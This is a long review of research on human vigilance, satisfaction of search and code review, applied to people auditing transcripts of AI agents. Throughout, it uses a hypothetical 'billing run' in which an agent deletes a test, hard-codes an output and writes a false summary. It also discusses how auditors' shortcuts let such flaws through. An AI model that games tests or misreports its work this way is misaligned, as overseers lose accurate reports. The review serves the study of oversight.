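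In a third experiment, some displays contained both a rabbit and a mask. People missed masks whether or not a rabbit was present. They found both targets in 61.6% of the displays that had both, almost exactly the 61.4% expected if the two finds were independent. Satisfaction of search would have lowered that figure, because finding the rabbit would have made people more likely to miss the mask.

When a display contained two category members, people found both 57% of the time, compared with an expected 42%. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding one may have reminded people to look for another. But each person saw only about 18 such displays, and these varied from four to 12 items. Both targets are easier to find in a small display, which would raise the share of double finds even if finding one target didn't affect finding the other.

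The equivalent instructions for the billing run would be to look for deleted tests and for "any other dishonest behavior". The deletion at step 40 matches the specific request, but the hard-coded output at step 310 is covered only by the vague one. On this evidence, auditors would be more likely to miss the hard-coded output even if the transcript had no other flaw. An audit team, like a researcher, could therefore mistakenly blame satisfaction of search for every missed second flaw.

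Reporting everything unusual also has drawbacks. Wolfe and colleagues cite a study of head scans from 5,800 patients in which about 10% had possible incidental findings. Doctors followed up about 3%, and most of those had no direct clinical consequences.

The gorilla that most radiologists missed in a chest scan is a more extreme case, because nobody had asked them to look for gorillas, even as part of a general category. It was a tribute to an earlier experiment in which people counted passes in a ball game, and about half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. According to Wolfe and colleagues, viewers of the ball game don't miss the gorilla if they are told to watch for it. A checklist could likewise keep auditors from missing flaws in transcripts, but only the kinds of flaws that someone had thought to list.

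## Does detection fall as a review goes on?

People who watch for brief, rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour. Experts who read breast X-rays at their own pace don't show the same clear decline, even over two-hour sessions, although they speed up and send fewer women for further tests. Reading a transcript is more like reading X-rays than watching for brief signals, so auditors' main risk may be reading faster and needing stronger evidence before they flag a flaw, rather than becoming less able to spot flaws.

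### The clock test

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched. In 1943, the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a dial whose pointer moved in small, regular jumps. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that the share of double jumps they caught fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later studies using many different tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

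This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. They note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's studies, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

### What makes the decline steeper

When signals are stronger, observers miss fewer of them and their performance declines less over time. Longer signals are also easier to detect, although lengthening them beyond about four seconds brings no further benefit.

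A higher event rate also makes the decline steeper, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. The event rate is the number of things per minute that an observer has to check, most of which are not signals.

Memory load is the third factor. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, some people listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise, so they could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Both groups reported fewer signals as time passed, but sensitivity fell only among people who had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute instead of 15.

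The effect of complexity is less clear. One researcher asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal onward. Others found little or no decline in people who monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours, but who missed many signals throughout.

### Tired, bored or less expectant

One explanation for the decline is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than people can restore it. This fits the effects of event rate and memory load, and it fits the fact that people rate these apparently easy tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic. But it doesn't easily explain why a telephone call can restore detection, since a call seems unlikely to replenish the supply.

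A rival explanation is that the task is too undemanding, so people's minds wander. This explains the telephone call better, but it doesn't easily explain why presenting events faster makes the decline worse.

People may also become less willing to report a signal as the session goes on, because they learn that signals are rarer than they expected. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is a low-prevalence effect that develops during the session. Consistent with this, people who train with frequent signals detect more signals in later tests, whether signals in those tests are common or rare.

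Klein and Feltmate conclude that there is some truth in each explanation, and that several causes often operate at once.

### One drop in hits, three causes

Researchers still disagree about whether people become worse at recognizing signals or report fewer of them. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out that the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations, and that false alarms are often too rare to help.

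Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 80% in the first half hour to 65% in the last, and each period contains 500 non-signals. The table shows how many false alarms to expect in the last half hour under three explanations for the fall. The observer's false-alarm rate starts at 10% in the confusing task and 0.1% in the easy one.

| Why hits fell from 80% to 65% | False alarms, confusing task | False alarms, easy task |
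|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity fell | 50 or more | 0.5 or more |
| Criterion became stricter | 21 | 0.1 |
| Observer stopped watching for 19% of the time | 41 | 0.4 |

In the confusing task, 50 false alarms would suggest a loss of sensitivity, and 21 would suggest a stricter criterion. In the easy task, the observer would probably make at most one false alarm in either case. The usual formula would then show a fall in d′, because the false-alarm rate is already so low that it can hardly drop along with the hit rate.

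Lapses of attention are also easy to mistake for lower sensitivity (d′) and a stricter criterion. In the confusing task, an observer who stopped watching 19% of the time would appear to have a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.5 instead of 0.2, although neither had changed while they were watching.

A 1995 analysis by Judi See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an apparent drop in sensitivity in most of them. David Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such drops are artifacts of low false-alarm rates. In their experiment, people responded to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words occasionally included an animal without four legs, which was easy to mistake for a target. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted responses to every word. When they compared responses to targets only with responses to these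 similar animals, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not change.

Other researchers objected that Thomson's group had overlooked much of the earlier evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani measured how detection varied with signal strength early and late in a session. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses later in the session. But when another team applied the same method to a larger dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artifacts, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

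### A million mammograms in two orders

In England, two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. If readers miss more cancers toward the end of a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be most likely to miss cancers in the same women. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* therefore predicted that reversing the order for one reader would catch more cancers.

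Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report results from 46 screening centers, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to be read by the first and second readers in the same order or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
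| Women recalled for more tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases where readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

This alone doesn't show that individual readers stayed alert, because reversing the order might fail to improve detection for other reasons. At most centers, for example, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. But the result was the same at the 16 centers that prevented this, and a separate analysis looked at first readers more directly. Their odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval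 0.93 to 1.05). Over the same 40 cases, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

The trial leaves several possibilities open. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, although most of the decline in a typical laboratory task happens within that time. The researchers did not record breaks or control working conditions, and readers did not follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. The researchers also did not yet know which women had cancers that both readers had missed.

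### Longer sessions and breaks

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, returned to the trial's data with three years of follow-up, which revealed 2,046 cancers that screening had not detected. Readers often go straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers could track them over up to 200 women's cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading that many cases took most readers over two hours.

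| Position since last break | Women the reader would recall |
|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% |
| 40th woman | 3.99% |
| 100th woman | 3.69% |
| 200th woman | 3.24% |

Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th. Their d′ did not change noticeably, but their criterion became stricter. Recalls also fell when readers took the same batches in reverse, so the order of the women did not cause the fall.

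Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection, but their data don't rule out a modest fall. They estimated that every five additional women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8% (range: 21% fall to 3% rise).

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The English study estimated a fall of about 4% over 100 women, so the two results may be closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. But the Norwegian researchers did not count missed cancers, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

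Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter, but that this reduced the Norwegians' cancer detection more because they began from a different threshold. Ana and Ben, the invented auditors, show how this could happen. If both raise their criterion by 0.3 for the same 1,000 transcripts, Ana, the stricter of the two, misses 12 more flaws than before and avoids 11 false alarms, while Ben misses six more and avoids 74. Becoming stricter during a session therefore makes an already strict auditor miss more additional flaws than a lenient one.

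Breaks partly reset readers' threshold for recall. Readers initially recalled about 5% of women after breaks of at least eight hours, compared with 4.7% across all breaks of 20 minutes or more. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one center, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

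The trial offers some evidence on time of day. With its two groups combined, pairs of readers detected cancer in 0.85% of women, whether the batch was the first of the day for both readers or a later one for both. This doesn't compare particular hours, and it leaves out night work, when lack of sleep harms vigilance most.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue among the causes of inattention and recommends short mental breaks. The English results don't show that fatigue is harmless, because readers could stop when they chose. Tired readers may have taken a break before reaching the 200th woman, leaving only the more alert readers in the later data. The researchers found the same pattern when they grouped sessions by minimum length, but that can't show how a tired reader would have performed if forced to continue.

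### From radar screens to transcripts

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to catch each double jump, but an auditor can look at step 310 of the billing run for as long as necessary and return to it later. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that mammography differs from radar partly because the images don't disappear and readers set their own pace.

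Transcripts also vary more than a moving pointer, and they have meaning. An auditor follows an agent's attempt to solve a problem, which may hold attention better than waiting for a double jump. But some runs are repetitive, like those full of near-identical refusals. Network security analysts investigate long lists of automated alerts, most of them false alarms, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous. Auditors who check an AI reviewer's flags one after another would have a similar job.

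Control over pace also has limits. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, 22 baggage screeners showed little decline at low and medium workloads but did decline at high ones. An auditor who nominally sets their own pace may still be unable to slow down with 72 transcripts to read in a day.

The effect of memory load could also apply to audits. To see that the agent's closing summary is false, an auditor has to remember the test that disappeared at step 40, much as Parasuraman's listeners had to remember a tone. The hard-coded output at step 310 is also a weak signal. These features make a loss of sensitivity more plausible, but nobody appears to have measured such a loss in people reading transcripts.

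Faster reading and a stricter criterion are the effects most likely to carry over, since both appeared in experts doing real, self-paced work. If an auditor sped up as much as the English readers did, a transcript that took 40 minutes at the start of a session would take 30 by the end. Faster reading did little measurable harm in mammography, perhaps because experts can take in much of an image at a glance. An auditor can't take in a 10,000-word transcript that way, and one who skipped a quarter of the text might never see the flaw.

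Fading attention may also make satisfaction of search worse. Adamo and colleagues report that people who did poorly on a vigilance test missed more second targets after finding a first. But this finding compares different people, so it doesn't show that one person misses more second targets as a session goes on.

### Time, position and trust

An auditor who misses a flaw at step 310, in the third hour of a review, may be tired. But the flaw is also in the middle of a long document, and the hundreds of steps before it in which the agent did nothing wrong may have built trust in the agent. Time on task, position in the document and trust usually increase together, so a graph of misses against step number can't separate their effects.

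Time on task is about the auditor's state, whatever they are reading, while position is about where the flaw is. A fresh auditor might read the opening closely and skim the middle because the middle seems less important. The position of a file affects code review too. Trust is about what the auditor has learned about a particular agent. After fifty good runs, they may stop checking its claims, even when they are rested and reading the first page. Trust resembles the low-prevalence effect, but it should apply less to an agent the auditor doesn't know.

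The three causes predict different patterns of recovery:

| Cause of the misses | After a break, same transcript | No break, new transcript, same agent | No break, new transcript, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Detection recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Position in the document | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers |
| Trust in the agent | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |

The differences may be less clear in practice. If a telephone call could revive Mackworth's observers, starting on a new agent might revive a tired auditor. A visible failure could also make the auditor suspicious again, even without rest.

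An audit team could also separate the causes by varying the reading order. As in the mammography trial, two auditors could read the same queue in opposite orders, which would separate the effect of time on task from the difficulty of the transcripts. If every transcript came from the same agent, this would not separate time on task from trust in the agent, so the team would need to mix agents or start some auditors with a run of bad transcripts.

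The effect of position is harder to isolate because the steps of a run make little sense in reverse. The team could instead create two versions of a transcript, with the same flaw early in one and late in the other, and have a separate group of fresh auditors read each. Auditors would still have been reading for longer when they reached the late flaw, so a third group could spend that extra time on an unrelated transcript before reading the version with the early flaw. If this group caught the early flaw as often as fresh auditors did, while readers of the late-flaw version missed theirs, time on task would be unlikely to explain the misses.

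## What happens when people check code and the work of AI agents?

Code reviewers often miss bugs that are in plain view, and at least some bugs are easier to miss in the last file than in the first. Developers who check an AI agent's code are often confident in it when it is wrong. Nobody appears to have properly tested whether finding one bug makes a reviewer miss another in code or transcripts.

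### The first file and the last

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's changes before they become part of a program. On the website GitHub, the colleague submits these changes as a pull request, and reviewers comment on particular lines. GitHub lists the changed files alphabetically, so a file's position usually has little to do with its importance.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Reviewers had commented on 26,685 of them. Files near the top of a pull request's file list received more comments than files further down, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. In their model, the odds of receiving any comment were about a quarter lower for the last of five files than for the first.

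Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs. A reviewer may point out a problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, although one of the researchers read 100 pull requests and found such comments in only eight. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug. The researchers randomized which bug came first and didn't tell the participants that there were any.

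One bug was a corner case, an error that appears only at the edge of a range. Under the documented rules, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program double the shipping cost of British orders after adding the correct surcharge.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
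|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The detection rate for the corner case fell by 25 percentage points, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about two-fifths. The odds of finding it (finds divided by misses) fell by 64%, from 34/22 to 18/32.

The difference for the missing break was not statistically significant, but position may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding it in the first file, relative to the last, runs from about a third lower to about three times as high, and the effects of position on the two bugs don't differ significantly from each other. Participants' paired results suggest a more general effect, since 34 people found only the bug in their first file and 16 found only the bug in their last.

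Position may still matter more for some bugs. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation. A missing break is a familiar pattern, and one participant always looked for it, having made the same mistake before. Fregnan and colleagues offer this difference in effort as an explanation for their two bugs but didn't test it. In the billing run, the deleted test is more like the missing break. The hard-coded output is more like the corner case, because an auditor has to compare the line with what a test expects. If effort is the reason, a late position would reduce detection of quiet flaws more than of loud ones.

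They also cite an experiment by Tobias Baum's group in which reviewers with larger working memory capacity found more bugs whose signs were spread over several places in the code. Capacity was only weakly related to finding other bugs. The signs that the billing run's summary is false are also spread out.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This is consistent with fading attention, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a file's position from the effect of time already spent reading. About three-quarters of participants said a bug's position hadn't influenced whether they found it.

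Reviewers don't always read files in the listed order either. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, studied the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back up the list at least once to comment. Some reviewers seemed to start with the largest change, others with the tests. When reviewers commented on many files, they stayed closer to the list's alphabetical order. Comment order is only a rough guide to reading order, because a reviewer may read everything in order and comment afterwards. Auditors may also read a transcript out of order, for example by starting with the closing summary and working backward.

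### Bugs that surface later

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, used 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects to examine whether a file's position in the list was related to bugs missed in review. They counted a file as having a latent bug, one the earlier review had missed, if the next pull request to change the file included a bug fix in it. The share of files with latent bugs rose from 56.7% at the top of the list to 61.5% at position 30.

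This difference is small, at 48 more files in every 1,000. The correlation between position and latent bugs was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. With 756,814 file records, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether position caused the difference. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, so comparing position 1 with position 30 partly compares pull requests of all sizes with very large ones. The share of files with latent bugs varied more with size than with position. It was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with 20 or more. Alphabetical order may also put certain kinds of code first, and Rahman and colleagues did not control for how complex a file was or how often people changed it.

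The measure of latent bugs is also imprecise. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of changes, but a fix could repair a bug older than the review or respond to a later requirement. More than half of the files counted as having a latent bug. Such a noisy measure can hide a real effect, so the small rise doesn't contradict the 25-point drop in the experiment, but it adds little support. Rahman and colleagues describe their results as associations, not as evidence of cause. However, they misquote the experiment as finding that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The 64% was a drop in the odds of detection, and it applied to only one of the two bugs.

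Their results on comments may be more useful to an audit team. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 9%. Files with comments were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later, possibly because reviewers comment most on code that looks risky. Whatever the reason, the number of notes an auditor attaches to a transcript is a poor measure of how well they have checked it.

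### Does one bug hide another?

Because each participant in the file-position experiment reviewed code with two bugs, Fregnan and colleagues could check whether finding one was related to finding the other:

| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Found neither bug | 30 |
| Found only the corner case | 26 |
| Found only the missing break | 24 |
| Found both | 26 |

If the two finds were independent, about 25 people would have found both. The actual number was 26, so there is no sign that one find interfered with the other.

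This is weak evidence against satisfaction of search. Careful reviewers tend to find more bugs of every kind, which raises the number of people who find both. That could hide any tendency to miss the second bug after finding the first. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed versions of the code with only one of the bugs, like the single-face scenes in the forest experiment.

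Reviewers on GitHub can usually see one another's comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) suspected that a comment about one kind of bug would distract later reviewers from other kinds. They gave each of 85 developers one of two code changes to review. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind.

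In one of the changes, the comment was about a null value, a missing value that can crash a program if the code uses it. Reviewers rarely check for null values passed in from elsewhere, because they assume another part of the program has already checked. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Topic of the comment | Bug left to find | Found with comment | Found without comment |
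|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Another null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the null value worked as a reminder, and developers who saw it were far more likely to find the other null-value bug. The comment about the corner case made no significant difference, presumably because developers were already looking for corner-case bugs.

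Perceptual set predicts that people looking for more bugs of one kind will miss bugs of other kinds. In both changes, developers who saw a comment found the bug of a different kind slightly less often, but neither difference was significant. Across the two changes, developers found it 63% of the time with a comment and 71% without. With only 85 people, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments do no harm. Their results are consistent with that, but equally consistent with a drop of 10 points, about as large as the drop a salient face caused among lay participants in the forest experiment.

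These developers also read about a bug that someone else had found, so they had no success of their own to be satisfied with and no discovery to puzzle over or write up. The comment may even have encouraged them to search longer, because it showed that the code contained bugs. The experiment therefore bears on perceptual set, but provides little evidence about early termination or resource depletion. The closest parallel in an audit is a transcript that already has notes from a colleague or an AI reviewer.

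Spadini and colleagues checked whether developers who found one bug themselves were less likely to find a second, and saw no significant effect. That check has the same weakness as the check in the file-position experiment.

The two experiments give some reason to doubt that satisfaction of search is as strong in code as in images, but they are too small and too indirect to show that it doesn't occur in code.

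### Wrong code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate Python skills, each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it contained a bug that made an automatic check fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, a bug that the check did not catch.

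The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct. Before handing in a solution, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing the code with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example that came with the task would not.

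The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects, and traced how far participants got in each:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
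| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. They recognized four more but did not fix them. An auditor only has to report a flaw, so counting those four as hits raises the figure to 45%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so neither average is a good guide to other work.

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. They had usually not worked out what might be wrong, so they never ran a test that could show the problem. The table does not record what people looked at, so some of them may have read the faulty line and seen nothing wrong. In the billing run, a general check would be to run the tests again or ask the agent whether it had cheated. A specific check would be to compare the lists of tests at the start and end of the run, which would show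 the deletion at step 40.

On average, participants were only slightly more confident in their solution when they had fixed the defect than when they had not. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An audit team that rechecked only the transcripts its auditors felt unsure about would therefore not find most of the flaws they had missed.

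Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time came after they found the bug, when they had to get it fixed and test the new version, just as reporting finds took time in the forest experiment. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have exposed the other defects.

Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. People may know when they are being thorough, or finding a bug may have made them feel thorough, since they gave the ratings after the task. Ratings from different people were not comparable, because people who generally gave higher ratings did not generally check more.

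People who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that measured an auditor's diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rank the better auditor lower.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. These results support treating lack of expertise as a separate cause of misses.

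An audit could be harder than these tasks. Participants checked one short function and could run it, while an auditor may have hundreds of steps to check and no way to repeat them. Two-thirds of the tasks also contained a bug, a far higher rate than that of flaws in most audits. But an audit could also be easier, because auditors know that their job is to find flaws, whereas these participants were trying to finish a programming task.

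### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected that an agent's obvious mistake would make people check its next piece of work more carefully, and varied the order of the tasks to test this. Participants completed two rounds of tasks, each with one correct solution, one silent defect and one visible failure.

Overall, the visible failure made no difference. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before it in a round and 40% of those that came after it. But the result looked different when the researchers divided the second group:

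| Position of the silent defect in the round | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after it | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with one correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The researchers suggest that the failure made people briefly more alert, and that a single success was enough to restore their trust. They had heard similar accounts in interviews with 12 other AI users. One person began to check more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another stopped examining a system's work after deciding it was doing a good job.

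The evidence for such a rapid change is thin, and the researchers call it suggestive. Only six people contributed to the group with 11 tasks. In the test that allowed for this, the difference between 50% and 9% was barely significant (p = 0.046). It remained significant after an adjustment for the difficulty of each task, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 successes make 13, while 40% of 35 tasks is 14, and one more success in the group of 11 would double its rate.

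The 9% is also lower than we would expect if extra alertness had simply worn off, since the rate should then have returned to about 39%, its level before a visible failure. To fall so far below that, people would have needed to trust the agent more after a failure and a success than they had before either. Chance seems more likely to account for part of the drop.

The experiment doesn't test satisfaction of search, because the failure and the silent defect were in different tasks and the automatic check found the failure for the participants. But it raises the possibility that an obvious flaw can help an auditor. Someone who finds the deleted test at step 40 of the billing run may read the next steps more suspiciously. If trust returns as quickly as Dissanayake and colleagues suspect, though, the auditor would have plenty of time to regain it in the 270 steps before the hard-coded output.

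Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. The share who made some additional check was about the same in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second round the checks exposed the defect more often and participants more often understood what they saw. Average confidence hardly changed. One person said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap. But everyone was shown how their solutions had done, so the improvement may owe as much to practice as to feedback.

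### How developers check agents at work

The laboratory tasks gave people a reason to check every solution. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers what they do in their own jobs. The developers put much of their effort into preparation, such as restricting what the agent could do, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. When they looked at its logs, they skimmed them.

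The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and how much they checked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found an agent's code hard to review because they had not written it, and because each correction could change other parts of the code, so they had to review all of it again.

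To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. Each could let a flaw in the billing run through:

| Shortcut | Why it could fail in the billing run |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan to fix the rounding bug need not mention deleting a test |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The remaining tests pass because of the flaws |
| Skim the output, reasoning and summary for anything odd | The summary is false, and the reasoning never mentions the hard-coded output |
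| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | Someone new to billing code may take the hard-coded output for a normal special case |

An auditor who used all four would seem to have several reasons to approve the run, but all of them would depend on the agent's honesty. The same is true when developers ask an agent to review its own work. One interviewee gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer if they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

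Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. The shortcuts are reasonable for a developer who wants working software, but harder to defend in an audit for cheating, because an agent that cheats may still produce a sensible plan, passing tests and a reassuring summary.

These interviews show which habits exist, but they don't measure how common those habits are or how many flaws they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 regularly used agents. The interviews were held in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on longer work, which may have made both closer monitoring and skimming more common.

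### Approving one command at a time

Some coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command, so their users must make many small safety decisions in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people examine plans more closely either, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether, which is better evidence that many users find the requests a burden.

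Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

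If the testers rejected ordinary requests as often as real users do (3% of the time), then late in a session they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Without their actual rejection rate for ordinary requests, we can't tell whether they had stopped reading or had become more reluctant to refuse.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but the rarity of dangerous commands or growing trust in the agent could also explain it. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for example by approving everything quickly and so getting through more requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the early and late groups may not be comparable.

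The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, which may have lowered the refusal rate. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, the dangerous command was on the screen and the tester had to respond to it before continuing, which made it harder to overlook than nearly all flaws in a transcript.

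Approving an agent's commands is still a different job from auditing its transcripts. Approval requests interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and each takes only a moment to dismiss. An auditor sets out to find flaws and can see what happened after each command. The results probably apply best to auditors who check an AI reviewer's flags one after another, with only a few seconds for each.

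## Which changes to the reviewer's task or screen reduce misses?

In experiments, reviewers missed fewer targets when they were told what kind of problem to look for, when they searched for one kind at a time, and when they saw a case again later with the target they had already found removed. Researchers have tested the first of these changes on code, but apparently none of them on transcripts. Checklists have had mixed results. A redesigned display of an AI agent's work made people faster and more confident, but people using it missed just as many of the agent's errors.

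### Saying what to look for

People often miss targets that fall under a vague request such as "report anything else that looks wrong". In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more specific request helps. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security weaknesses. It could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

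One group received no special instructions, and the other three learned that the researchers were interested in security. Two of those groups also had to fill in a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit the code. Each checklist covered both weaknesses.

| Instructions | Found the log weakness | Found the MD5 weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
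| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also describes developers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a weakness, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain from one sentence of guidance was still very large. The share of weaknesses found rose from 12% without instructions to 54% across the other three groups, about four and a half times as high.

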